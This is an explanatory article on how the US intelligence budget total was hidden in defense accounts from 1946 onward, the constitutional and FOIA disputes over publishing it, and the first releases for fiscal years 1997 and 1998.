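# Public release of the US intelligence budget total

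## What the intelligence budget total covers and how it was hidden

Congress provided $101.1 billion for US intelligence in fiscal year 2025, according to *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table on the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Of that, $73.3 billion went to the National Intelligence Program (NIP), which serves national decision-makers and funds the entire CIA. The other $27.8 billion went to the Military Intelligence Program (MIP), the Defense Department's separate budget for intelligence that supports military operations.

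A topline is a budget total with no breakdown by agency or program. The government now publishes both toplines every year but very little else about the money. It published neither for about half a century, then released totals for 1997 and 1998, stopped, and started again in 2007, when Congress passed a law requiring it to publish the NIP figure. Opponents of release argued that even an annual total could help a foreign adversary. Supporters answered that taxpayers had a right to know it and that adversaries would learn nothing useful from it. The same dispute could arise over any large secret program, including a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

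Both sides tend to talk as if everyone knew what the total counts. It is less obvious than it looks.

### The agencies and the two programs

A statute defines the "intelligence community" as a list of 18 organizations. *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists them by department. Nine belong to the Defense Department (which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War), including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are not part of any department. The other seven, including the FBI's intelligence branch and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, belong to civilian departments.

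The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), whose office has led the intelligence community since 2005, manages the National Intelligence Program (NIP), which funds all 18 members of the community. An under secretary of defense manages the Military Intelligence Program (MIP), whose money stays within the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a program belongs mainly to the NIP if it supports more than one department or agency, as satellite imagery does, or provides a service that several agencies share, such as secure communications. It belongs mainly to the MIP if it meets a need specific to the Defense Department.

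The statute excludes from the NIP only military programs that gather intelligence "solely" for tactical operations, so a satellite whose pictures go to both the White House and a brigade commander is not excluded. In practice, such programs can draw on both budgets. The directors of the NSA and three other large defense agencies each manage both NIP and MIP money.

Older documents use other names for the same things:

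- The National Foreign Intelligence Program (NFIP) was the NIP's predecessor. It dates from the 1970s, when presidents began to pull the CIA's budget and the national-level parts of the defense budget into one program, and Congress renamed it in 2004.
- Tactical Intelligence and Related Activities (TIARA) covered the intelligence that each military service gathered for its own units.
- The Joint Military Intelligence Program (JMIP), created in 1994, covered programs that served the whole Defense Department. In September 2005 the department merged it with TIARA to form the MIP.

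### Why one year has several totals

A US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Each fiscal year has several intelligence budget totals, and people who argue about "the" total do not always mean the same one.

The president begins the budget process by sending a request to Congress. For the National Intelligence Program (NIP), the agencies support the request with classified justification books, which go to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

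Congress then has two jobs, led by different committees. One is to pass an authorization act, which permits the activities and sets amounts for them. The National Security Act forbids agencies to spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity that Congress has not specifically authorized, so this step has legal force, but the public text contains almost no information. *Senate Report 119-51*, from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes the bill for fiscal year 2026, in which one section authorizes appropriations for intelligence and the next leaves the amounts to a classified schedule. Congress passed the final version as one division of the much larger defense authorization act, according to the committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

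An appropriation, the law that provides the money, need not match the authorization. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, a February 2007 survey of the disclosure debate, cites reports that appropriators in 1992 gave intelligence significantly less than the authorization act allowed. There was no intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2006. Congress instead declared the money authorized in one paragraph of the defense appropriations act.

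The amount Congress appropriates can also differ from the amount requested. For fiscal year 2024, the president asked for $72.4 billion for the NIP and Congress provided $76.5 billion. For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for the MIP, less than the $33.6 billion requested, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). Differences of this size are common. Congress provided $839.2 billion in the main defense appropriations for fiscal year 2026, $8.4 billion more than the Defense Department had requested, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) summary.

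Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation, which adds money outside the annual appropriations, usually for an emergency. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, supplementals became a regular way to pay for routine intelligence work, and in 2003 the House Intelligence Committee complained that they were damaging long-term planning. A total that left them out would understate the spending. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) shows that the official $73.3 billion for fiscal year 2025 includes them.

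### How the money disappeared from the public accounts

The concealment began as an improvisation. On January 22, 1946, President Truman set up the Central Intelligence Group, a small coordinating body with representatives from the State, War and Navy Departments. It was not an agency and had no appropriation, so the three departments were to supply its people and offices from their existing funds. An agency more than a year old might need Congress to fund it specifically, so the group's spending might have become unlawful in January 1947.

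General Hoyt Vandenberg, who became the second Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) in June 1946, arranged a "working fund". The departments allotted money to it under the supervision of the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, and the group paid its costs from it. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether all three departments contributed, and thought the richer War and Navy Departments were more likely to have done so. The published accounts showed the money as the departments' own, and members of Congress reportedly insisted that the transfers stay secret.

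The National Security Act of 1947 turned the group into the Central Intelligence Agency, which took over its staff, property and records. The Act did not set out how the new agency would get its money, so the working arrangement continued.

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 made that arrangement permanent, mainly through two provisions. The first let the CIA receive from other agencies any sums that the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, approved. The second let the CIA spend those sums "without regard to limitations of appropriations from which transferred". Normally, money that Congress votes for one purpose can be spent only on that purpose, so funds for military supplies could not pay an agent abroad. The 1949 act lifted that restriction once the money had moved to the CIA. Congress could therefore vote the CIA's budget inside another agency's account, the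 Budget Bureau could approve the transfer, and no public document had to show it.

Congress understood the act's purpose. Shortly after it passed, Representative Carl Vinson told the House, "This is how the Central Intelligence Agency gets its money." He said that the practice was as old as the agency, that the act merely legalized it, and that there was no other way to conceal what an efficient intelligence service cost.

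In practice, the government hid intelligence spending in the defense budget. The CIA is a civilian agency, so its money had to be transferred to it from the Defense Department. The NSA and the satellite agencies were already part of that department, so their money belonged in its budget anyway, and the government could keep it secret by using broad headings that didn't name them. The defense budget was also large enough to conceal the spending. Even now, intelligence comes to about 11 percent of national defense spending, and a sum of that size would have stood out in a smaller department's budget.

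Listing civilian intelligence costs under military labels also made the published defense budget look bigger than it was. The government's overall spending total could still be right, but the public had no true description of where part of the money went.

Some members of Congress did know. For decades a few senior appropriators handled the CIA's budget with a small staff. They evidently needed a guide to it, since the files of Representative George Mahon included a paper titled "CIA: Location of Budgeted Funds, Fiscal Year 1953", which is listed in *Intelligence Budget Data*, the Federation of American Scientists' archive of budget documents. Since the late 1970s any member has been able to read the classified amounts, but only in the intelligence committees' offices, and members are forbidden to repeat them.

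A few parts of the intelligence budget were public even when the total was secret. Congress printed the cost of the CIA's special retirement system ($239.4 million for fiscal year 2005), and the State Department published its intelligence bureau's budget request ($51 million for fiscal year 2007). Adding up such items would have given no idea of the total.

Publishing the total has not much changed how intelligence money is routed. Most of it is still in the defense bill, although the president's budget office now sends the CIA's share directly to the agency, bypassing the Defense Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its bill for fiscal year 2027, opens with a combined sum of nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

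### Where intelligence stops

The intelligence budget total depends on what counts as intelligence, whether or not the government hides any of the spending. The Congressional Research Service concedes that the limits of the intelligence budget are "to some extent, arbitrary".

Embassy reporting, for example, is very useful to intelligence analysts, but the government does not class it as intelligence and neither program includes its cost. The MIP excludes weapon systems whose main purpose is not intelligence, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that carries out strikes and can also watch the ground, and the AWACS radar aircraft. Some intelligence work at the Department of Homeland Security falls outside both programs because it serves only that department. The cost of running a military base that hosts an intelligence unit probably appears elsewhere in the budget.

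The reasons for these choices are partly administrative and partly historical, and the choices change over time. In 1994 James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, called the tactical programs a "loose amalgamation of activities that may vary from year to year", depending on what each military service decided to call tactical intelligence.

This matters to anyone who compares one year's total with the next. In a hypothetical first year, the NIP receives $70 billion and the MIP $25 billion. The NIP includes a $2 billion surveillance program whose product goes mostly to commanders in the field. The next year, officials decide that the program fits better in the MIP and move it there. The same people run the same equipment at the same cost, and nothing else in either budget changes.

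| Invented example, in billions of dollars | NIP | MIP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Year 2, program moved to the MIP | 68 | 27 | 95 |
| Year 2, program moved to an ordinary defense account instead | 68 | 25 | 93 |

A reader who saw only the NIP figure would conclude that the United States had cut national intelligence by nearly 3 percent, while one who saw only the MIP figure would report an 8 percent rise in military intelligence. Readers who have both figures can see that the total has not changed, which is a practical argument for publishing them together. But even both figures are not enough in the last row, where moving the program out of the intelligence budget lowers the combined total by $2 billion and government spending does not change.

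Conversely, a real $2 billion cut to the NIP would not show in its total if officials moved a $2 billion program into it from the MIP in the same year.

For fiscal year 2027 the president requested $81.9 billion for the NIP, the same as the year before, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The MIP request rose from $33.6 billion to $50.0 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives no breakdown and attributes the sum only to the secretary's strategic priorities. An outsider can't tell from the two published totals whether the increase of nearly half is a very large expansion of military intelligence or, at least in part, existing defense programs moved under the MIP heading.

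### Classification and the Freedom of Information Act

The government kept the total unpublished by hiding the money in other accounts. Classifying the total gave the government the legal ground it needed to refuse direct requests for the figure.

Officials classify information by formally deciding that its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know the information may then see it. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage officials expect. The president sets the classification rules by executive order, so the executive branch can classify or declassify a budget total without asking Congress, though Congress can pass a law that requires publication.

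The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal record and sue if an agency withholds it. To withhold a record, the agency must rely on one of nine exemptions, two of which matter for intelligence budgets. Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified. Exemption 3 covers records protected by other statutes, which for the CIA have included the National Security Act's provision protecting intelligence "sources and methods".

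Courts have read that phrase broadly. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), a citizen requested under FOIA the legal bills and fee arrangements of private lawyers the CIA had hired. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Exemption 3 applied because the protection for sources and methods covered these records. The ruling gave the CIA some reason to expect that its budget would be exempt too.

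## The constitutional duty to account for public money

Critics of intelligence budget secrecy also argued that the Constitution itself, independent of FOIA or any other statute, required the government to publish the total. Article I, section 9, clause 7 forbids drawing money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. It then requires the government to publish, "from time to time", a regular statement of its receipts and expenditures that covers "all public Money". Lawyers call this second requirement the Statement and Account Clause.

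The argument for disclosure goes like this:

- The clause covers "all public Money", and intelligence money is public money.
- It requires publication, so an account that only members of Congress can read is not enough.
- "From time to time" lets the government choose when to publish. That permits delay, but not permanent secrecy.

If all of that is right, the government must eventually publish at least one truthful figure for intelligence. The clause gives little guidance on how detailed that figure must be.

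### The text

Defenders of secrecy argue that the published accounts already include the CIA's spending, under other departments' names. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) includes a response from Gerhard Casper, a constitutional scholar. He thought the clause required a meaningful and accurate account, though not an intelligence total, and that an account could fail by lumping unconnected activities together. A defense budget that includes the CIA's money looks doubtful by that standard.

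Even opponents of disclosure agreed that Congress could not appropriate the whole government's money to the president's budget office and then report that the budget office had spent it. Both sides therefore accepted that some false labels would violate the clause, and disagreed only about how many would.

Opponents had a better point about which figure to publish. Eight senators who opposed release in 1977 noted that the clause covers receipts and expenditures, while the figure most people wanted released was the appropriation. This is a good objection to publishing the appropriation, but the executive branch could meet it by publishing what it had actually spent.

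The strongest textual evidence for disclosure is another clause of Article I, which requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings, except for parts that "in their Judgment require Secrecy". The framers therefore knew how to write an exception for secrets, but they wrote none for public money. The same eight senators cited the journal clause against disclosure, as proof that the founders accepted the need for discretion. Their reading seems weaker, since an exception to one duty is poor evidence of an unwritten exception to another.

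### What the framers said

George Mason of Virginia proposed the clause on September 14, 1787, in the last week of the Constitutional Convention, because he wanted an annual account of public spending. James Madison's notes of the debate, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, show that the objections were mostly about bookkeeping. Gouverneur Morris thought that an annual account would often be impossible. Rufus King complained that the word "expenditures" covered "every minute shilling".

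Madison proposed "from time to time" instead of "annually". The Articles of Confederation, the country's constitution at the time, required accounts every six months. Officials had often been unable to meet this schedule and had eventually stopped publishing accounts altogether. Only James Wilson came close to discussing secrecy, when he said that many financial operations could not properly be published "at certain times". The Convention adopted Madison's wording without opposition.

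The delegates considered a fixed annual duty to account for public money and rejected it. Because of that vote, the argument that the Constitution requires a new intelligence total every year probably fails.

Delegates openly discussed secrecy in June 1788 at Virginia's convention on ratifying the Constitution. Mason, by now an opponent of ratification, said that supporters had defended "from time to time" because some matters might require secrecy. He accepted secrecy for military operations and foreign negotiations, but not for the money spent on them, and he warned that such loose wording might allow spending to be "concealed forever". Patrick Henry, another opponent, foresaw a government that disposed of the nation's wealth "under the veil of secrecy". Henry Lee, a supporter, replied that the phrase plainly meant "short, convenient periods". Madison said that less frequent accounts would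 be fuller, but did not address the point about secrecy.

Most of the evidence that the clause permits permanent secrecy thus comes from people who campaigned against the Constitution and had reason to describe it at its worst. The main exception is a remark Madison had made five days earlier, defending the part of the Constitution that lets the government withhold "what in their judgment may require secrecy". In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), a case about the CIA's private lawyers, the D.C. Circuit took him to be talking about spending. But his words closely match the journal clause, and he had just mentioned the publication of Congress's proceedings, so he may have meant the journal. The court itself hesitated to draw a firm conclusion from that passage alone.

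### Early secret funds

The practice of the first presidents and Congresses supports secrecy more strongly than the framers' statements do. In January 1790 President Washington asked for a fund to pay for foreign affairs, and Congress provided one in July. Congress required him to account for the money but let him leave out "such expenditures as he may think it advisable not to specify". From 1793 a certificate from the president or the secretary of state was enough to account for a secret payment. In 1846 President Polk refused to tell the House what the fund had paid for. The D.C. Circuit found it hard to imagine stronger evidence of the framers' intent than this early practice, given that Washington had presided over the Convention.

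These precedents show that the government could hide who got the money and why, but they are much weaker evidence that it could hide the total. The Congressional Research Service points out that the early acts stated how much Congress was putting into each fund. The D.C. Circuit answered that the funds also paid for things other than intelligence, so no one could tell how much went to intelligence. That is true, but the stated amounts still gave the public a ceiling on secret spending, which it did not have during the Cold War.

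The closest precedent for a secret total is from 1811, when Congress secretly voted $100,000 for President Madison to take possession of parts of Spanish Florida. The government did not publish the act until 1818. This precedent counts against the view that Madison's clause ruled out secret sums. It is also consistent with reading the clause to permit delay but not permanent secrecy, because the secrecy ended after seven years. In 2005, by contrast, a judge let the CIA keep withholding budget figures dating back to 1947.

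On balance, the history supports a duty to publish a total eventually, but not a duty to publish it promptly or to say what the money bought.

### Three lawsuits

In 1967 William Richardson, a taxpayer, wrote to the Government Printing Office asking for the accounts that the government published to comply with the clause. The Treasury told him about its Combined Statement of receipts and expenditures and sent him copies of some of its reports. He wrote back to ask whether the CIA's special accounting rules did not "cast reflection upon the authenticity" of the statement. When his letters brought no satisfactory answer, he sued, calling the statement "a fraudulent document". He challenged a provision of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 that let the agency account for spending "solely on the certificate of the Director".

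In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Richardson had no standing to sue. Federal courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, which means, roughly, someone whom the disputed act has injured in a particular and concrete way. Richardson complained that without the figures he could not follow the government's actions or vote intelligently, but Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that he shared this complaint with every other member of the public. An earlier decision had let taxpayers challenge some spending laws, but it did not help Richardson because he was challenging a rule about accounts.

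Burger acknowledged the argument that if Richardson could not sue, no one could. He took this as a sign that the matter belonged to Congress and, in the end, to the voters. In a footnote he said the justices did not need to decide what the clause meant. He added that Congress had "plenary" (complete) power to demand whatever accounts it thought appropriate, and that the history suggested the framers meant to allow "some degree of secrecy".

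Justice William Douglas, dissenting, replied that this reduced the clause to "a nullity". Voters can already remove a member of Congress for any reason, so a duty that only elections enforce adds nothing to the Constitution. Douglas also thought people could not vote intelligently without at least a general idea of where the money went. This is a serious problem for Burger's position, because it leaves enforcement to voters who do not have the figures.

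Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented on narrower grounds. Stewart reasoned that Richardson was claiming the government owed him a document and had refused to hand it over, and that courts routinely settle such disputes. He thought Richardson might well lose but should have had the chance to argue his case. William Brennan also dissented.

The next plaintiff was Representative Michael Harrington of Massachusetts. In the D.C. Circuit's *Harrington v. Bush* (1977), he asked the court to declare certain CIA activities illegal and to stop the agency from using its special funding and reporting rules to carry them out. A three-judge panel held that he also lacked standing. Harrington had not claimed that the rules themselves violated the Statement and Account Clause, so the panel's comments on it were an aside. The judges wrote that the clause was "not self-defining" and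 that Congress was free to make exceptions for the CIA.

Statutes exempted the CIA's legal bills from FOIA, so Morton Halperin could win his suit over them only if the D.C. Circuit found those statutes unconstitutional. The three judges held without dissent that the Richardson decision barred him from raising the question. They admitted that one could reasonably argue the opposite, since the government had denied a specific request that a statute entitled him to make.

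The judges gave a second reason because the Supreme Court had split five to four and might one day narrow its ruling. They held that the framers had left it to Congress and the president to decide "whether, when, and in what detail" to disclose intelligence spending. Disclosure was therefore a "political question", which the Constitution assigns to the elected branches and courts may not decide.

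The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2007 that the courts had never had occasion to address the merits. That slightly understates Halperin's case, in which the judges examined the history at length and upheld secrecy for the fees. But they were ruling on payments to individual lawyers, and they relied partly on how detailed those items were. They decided that no court could make the government publish a total, without having to decide whether a government that never publishes one has done its duty. Judges in later FOIA suits over the intelligence budget followed that ruling, and the Congressional Research Service thought it unlikely that any court would order release under the clause.

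Burger mentioned in a footnote that Congress could get around this by passing a law giving citizens standing to sue. Witnesses told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977 that such a law would be a bad idea, and some thought Congress was better placed than the courts to decide about disclosure.

### Congress comes within one vote, 1974–1978

Senator Birch Bayh argued in a statement for the April 1977 hearings that when the courts leave a constitutional question undecided, the other branches must still make sure that their own conduct is constitutional. Congress might be failing in its duty, he said, if it adopted "a blanket policy of secrecy". His statement is printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Whether Disclosure of Funds Authorized for Intelligence Activities Is in the Public Interest* (1977).

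Both houses of Congress had already voted against disclosure. The Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 33 in 1974, and in October 1975 the House voted down a proposal to reveal the CIA's funds.

The question was reopened by the Church Committee, a temporary Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies. In April 1976 it concluded that the existing budget procedures violated the Statement and Account Clause. It recommended that the government publish the total every year, which it said would "begin to satisfy" the Constitution without damaging national security. A parallel House investigation, the Pike Committee, wanted a separate figure for each agency.

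The Church Committee voted 8 to 3 to publish the intelligence budget total itself. George H. W. Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence, then appealed to the members to reconsider, and President Ford wrote that disclosure could harm foreign intelligence. Senator Charles Mathias, who had voted for release, moved to let the full Senate decide, and his motion passed 6 to 5. Some members who favored release also worried that acting alone might hinder plans for a permanent oversight committee. The full Senate never took up the question, but it created the permanent committee, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, and told it to study disclosure.

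By the time the new committee held its hearings, Jimmy Carter had become president. His Director of Central Intelligence, Stansfield Turner, said that Carter had directed him not to object if the Senate released a single figure. Turner called the policy a major break with tradition, "not one without risk", and said intelligence officials would answer all further questions with "no comment". When a senator asked how he felt purely as an intelligence officer, he admitted he would be more comfortable if the figure stayed secret.

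The legal witnesses disagreed. Two law professors, Thomas Emerson of Yale and Ralph Spritzer of Pennsylvania, said that the clause required the government to publish at least a total. The CIA's current and former general counsels said that it did not, and the attorney general agreed with them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence regretted that it had not received the attorney general's reasoning.

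On May 25, 1977, the committee voted 9 to 8 to recommend that the Senate disclose the total appropriated for national foreign intelligence for fiscal year 1978. The majority mainly argued that the public was entitled to any information about its government whose release would do no harm. Opponents therefore had to show that disclosure would cause damage, and no witness had said that publishing one year's total would do so.

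The nine did not all have the same reasons. Adlai Stevenson thought the clause probably did not require disclosure and that the figure would give the public "little real information". He still wanted to publish it to end uninformed speculation and meet a legitimate demand from taxpayers. Walter Huddleston voted for a single figure, which he called "the beginning and the end", and nothing more.

The eight opponents included William Hathaway, who had presided over the hearings. They argued that no other country published such a figure, that totals for successive years would help hostile intelligence services, and that Congress would be unable to stop at one number. They wrote that "two hundred and ten million Americans" could not oversee such a sensitive subject.

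The full Senate did not act on the recommendation. In 1978 the House intelligence committee held its own hearings and concluded unanimously that there was "no persuasive reason" to think disclosure would serve the public interest. Congress then did not return to the subject for more than a decade.

### Nonbinding promises and binding refusals, 1991–1995

The Senate intelligence committee tried again in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. Its bill would have required the government to publish three totals a year: the amount requested, the amount authorized and the amount the agencies committed. It left out the amount appropriated because that money was spread over so many budget lines that the committee doubted anyone could add it up in time.

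The House bill had nothing similar, and President George H. W. Bush's administration was opposed. The two chambers settled on a "sense of Congress" provision, a nonbinding statement of opinion that from 1993 the total "should be disclosed to the public in an appropriate manner". Bush, who had argued against disclosure in the 1970s, said on signing the bill that the amounts should stay classified. Robert Gates, his nominee for Director of Central Intelligence, had told senators that he personally had no problem with releasing the total. Congress repeated the provision in 1992, again to no effect.

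Supporters of disclosure hoped for more from President Clinton, but in October 1993 his budget office told the Senate that the administration opposed it too. The votes in Congress went as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service:

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 1993 | House | Barney Frank's amendment to require disclosure | 169 | 264 |
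| November 10, 1993 | Senate | Howard Metzenbaum's "sense of Congress" amendment | 52 | 48 |
| July 19, 1994 | House | Dan Glickman's amendment to require annual reports | 194 | 221 |
| September 13, 1995 | House | Frank's amendment to require disclosure | 154 | 271 |

The only proposal that passed would have required nothing. It failed because House negotiators, citing their chamber's vote in August, refused to accept it.

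Much of the argument was now about money. Many of those who voted for Frank's 1993 amendment also wanted to cut the intelligence budget, and people on both sides expected publication to lead to demands for cuts. Metzenbaum said openly, "I think the American people would object to spending so much on intelligence." He asked why, if they would object, the government was spending it. Glickman, who chaired the House intelligence committee, argued that without a national security reason, secrecy only kept taxpayers from knowing what they paid. In late 1993 the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and other senior members of Congress urged Clinton to disclose the level of spending, "although not the details".

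James Woolsey, Clinton's first Director of Central Intelligence, thought this distinction would not last. He told the House committee that a single number "communicates really nothing" until people know what goes into it, and that any public debate about raising or lowering it would force officials to explain it while foreign governments listened. John Warner, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, also fought disclosure, although his predecessor had supported it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of the eight opponents in 1977, came to support disclosure. In October 1993 he proposed a binding disclosure requirement, which he soon withdrew.

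In 1994 the House Appropriations Committee mistakenly published budget figures for national intelligence, military intelligence and the CIA, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013). The next year the House rejected disclosure again, by a wider margin than in either of its two previous votes.

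## The first releases, for 1997 and 1998

In 1994, the year before the House vote, Congress had also passed a law setting up the Commission on the Roles and Capabilities of the United States Intelligence Community. Among other things, Congress asked it "to what extent, if any" the government should disclose the intelligence budget. It became known as the Aspin-Brown Commission, or the Brown Commission, after the two former defense secretaries who led it, Les Aspin and Harold Brown.

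*Accountability and Oversight*, a chapter of the Brown Commission's March 1, 1996 report, recommended that the president publish two totals at the start of each year's budget cycle: the amount appropriated for the current fiscal year and the amount requested for the next. Each total would combine national, defense-wide and tactical intelligence. The chapter added that "no further disclosures should be authorized."

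They conceded that a published total would convey only limited information, but argued that it would show the public what share of federal spending went to intelligence and might help restore confidence in the agencies. They saw no significant security risk, and noted that Britain and Australia had published their totals "without adverse effect".

Supporters of disclosure later emphasized that the recommendation was unanimous. But Representative Porter Goss of Florida, who had served on the commission, said in a May 2000 House debate that the members had wanted a consensus report and had chosen not to make a big issue of the budget total. The debate is printed in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000). Goss also said the members had not debated whether totals for successive years would reveal trends. They did mention that worry among the opponents'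 arguments in the chapter, but they did not answer it directly.

The members were also less strict about detail than their recommendation implied. Their report charted the agencies' relative funding without dollar amounts, but one agency on the chart, the Defense Mapping Agency, had already published its budget of about $826 million. In *Intelligence Agency Budgets*, the Federation of American Scientists used that figure to work out the chart's scale and estimate the other agencies' budgets.

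### Clinton's offer to Congress

The Clinton administration had opposed disclosure in 1993 but changed its position within two months of the report. On April 23, 1996, the White House announced that Clinton had "authorized Congress to make public the total appropriation". The next day John Deutch, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), told Congress that the president was persuaded that disclosing the annual amount "will inform the public and will not, in itself, harm intelligence activities". The Federation of American Scientists' *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, from a later lawsuit, quotes both statements.

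The commission had asked the president to publish the figures, but Clinton instead invited Congress to publish one of them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, supported disclosure of the total appropriation by Congress in its *Statement of Administration Policy* on that year's Senate intelligence bill, but opposed a requirement to release the president's request.

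Clinton did not need Congress to release the total. Representative Larry Combest, who chaired the House intelligence committee and opposed disclosure, made this point on May 22, 1996, in a debate recorded in the Congressional Record as *Amendment Offered by Mr. Conyers*. He said the president could call a news conference and announce the number that day, and was looking for "congressional cover". Combest was also right that the commission had asked the president to disclose it.

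The House then voted 248 to 176 against an amendment by John Conyers of Michigan to require disclosure. The Senate had approved similar language, but it did not become law. The annual total was still classified, although Clinton had said publicly that releasing it would do no harm.

### The 1997 lawsuit

Steven Aftergood saw that this position would be awkward to defend in court. He ran the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research and advocacy group. In 1996 he asked the CIA under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for the total intelligence appropriation for fiscal year 1997.

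The CIA refused, citing both Exemption 1, for properly classified information, and Exemption 3, for information that other statutes protect. When Aftergood appealed, it withdrew the Exemption 3 claim. He stated in *Declaration of Plaintiff Steven Aftergood*, filed in a later case, that a CIA official wrote to him on January 17, 1997, to say that the agency had cited the "sources and methods" protection by mistake, and apologized. The CIA had conceded the same point in 1995, over his request for the 1991 total.

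This concession weakened the CIA's case, because without that broad protection the agency had to rely on the classification alone. Clinton's executive order on classification allowed officials to classify information only if its release "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and Clinton had said that releasing the annual total would not harm intelligence activities. The Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *FAS Sues CIA for Budget Disclosure* (1997) sets out Aftergood's argument that the total therefore could not be properly classified, and that FOIA required the CIA to release it.

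He sued on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists on May 19, 1997, represented by Kate Martin, director of the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group. "Neither CIA nor Congress has been able to shake this budget number loose," he said in the federation's announcement of the suit, so the federation would do it.

Conyers offered his amendment again on July 9, while the case was pending. He produced a letter from Stansfield Turner, President Carter's DCI, who wrote that he had believed since shortly after taking office in 1977 that releasing the total would do no harm. Turner had sounded less sure in his 1977 testimony. Conyers also said that only four members had gone to read the classified figures, according to the Congressional Record's *House Debate on Intelligence Budget Disclosure* (1997). By October both chambers had rejected disclosure for the year.

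A court deadline led the CIA to release the budget total. The docket of *Aftergood v. CIA* (1997), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows that Judge Thomas Hogan ordered the agency to file its motion for summary judgment, a request to win the case without a trial, by September 24. The agency got an extension to October 8. On October 7 it asked for one more week, either to file the motion or to "make a disclosure" that would resolve the case. It released the total on October 15, the last day of the extension it had requested. The two sides settled, and the court dismissed the case on December 12 without ruling on whether the CIA had been entitled to withhold the total.

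Aftergood told reporters that the CIA had no real choice. "Legally, they were in a bind," he said in Government Executive's *CIA Declassifies Budget*. The CIA would have had to explain to the court under oath how releasing the figure would damage national security. But the president, whose authority the CIA was using to classify the figure, had said that releasing it wouldn't.

Still, the CIA might have won. Courts usually defer to the government on classification, and the CIA could have argued that a general remark by the president was not an order to declassify. Hogan accepted that argument two years later in the case of the 1999 total. It would have been harder to make for 1997, because Clinton's offer concerned the appropriations Congress was about to pass, which were for that fiscal year. By releasing the figure, the CIA avoided a ruling that Aftergood could have cited in later years.

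### What Tenet released and what he reserved

George Tenet, who had become DCI in July, announced in a short statement that the total appropriated for "intelligence and intelligence-related activities" in fiscal year 1997 was $26.6 billion (CIA, *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget*, 1997).

That phrase covers all three budgets that existed at the time, so the modern equivalent is the sum of the NIP and MIP totals. Comparing the 1997 figure with a later NIP total alone will understate the growth.

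The figure came out two weeks after fiscal year 1997 ended, too late to influence the spending it described. It did correct the public's impression of the budget's size, which press reports had commonly put at about $30 billion, roughly an eighth too high.

Tenet gave two reasons for the release, much the same as Deutch's in 1996. It did not jeopardize the agencies' ability to carry out their missions, and it served "to inform the American people". He said the president would have preferred to act with Congress but the lawsuit did not allow it. He did not concede that FOIA or the Constitution required him to publish anything. The Federation of American Scientists (1997) called the release the government's first acknowledgment since World War II of the size of its intelligence spending, and noted that getting it had taken a lawsuit.

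Tenet also promised that the administration would draw "a firm line" at the total and keep withholding all classified figures for particular agencies and programs. He was directly answering opponents who had predicted since the 1970s that releasing one number would lead to demands for more.

His condition on future totals mattered more in the short run. He wrote that the government would consider releasing them only after determining whether they "could cause harm to the national security by showing trends over time". Deutch had spoken of "the annual amount", which sounds as if he meant every year's figure. But he had also said that disclosure would do no harm "in itself", which left open the possibility that a total could be harmful when compared with those from other years.

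A single total cannot show a trend, so the condition did not restrict the 1997 release. Each later total would reveal another year's change, making it easier to argue for ending publication. Tenet did not say how large a change would count as harmful. He also set no deadline for deciding, and a later total would stay secret if he never considered it.

### A second total but not a third

On March 20, 1998, Tenet released the fiscal year 1998 total of $26.7 billion. In the CIA's *Disclosure of the Aggregate Intelligence Budget for FY98* (1998), he recalled his earlier condition and said that, "after careful review", he had determined that this release would not harm national security or intelligence sources and methods. This time the fiscal year was only about half over, and Congress was already considering the next year's budget.

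Aviation Week described the release as the first voluntary disclosure of US intelligence spending. It was voluntary in that no lawsuit was pending, but Aftergood had requested the figure in October 1997, appealed in December when the CIA did not answer in time, and then told the agency he intended to sue. Nobody outside the government knows whether Tenet would have released the figure without that warning.

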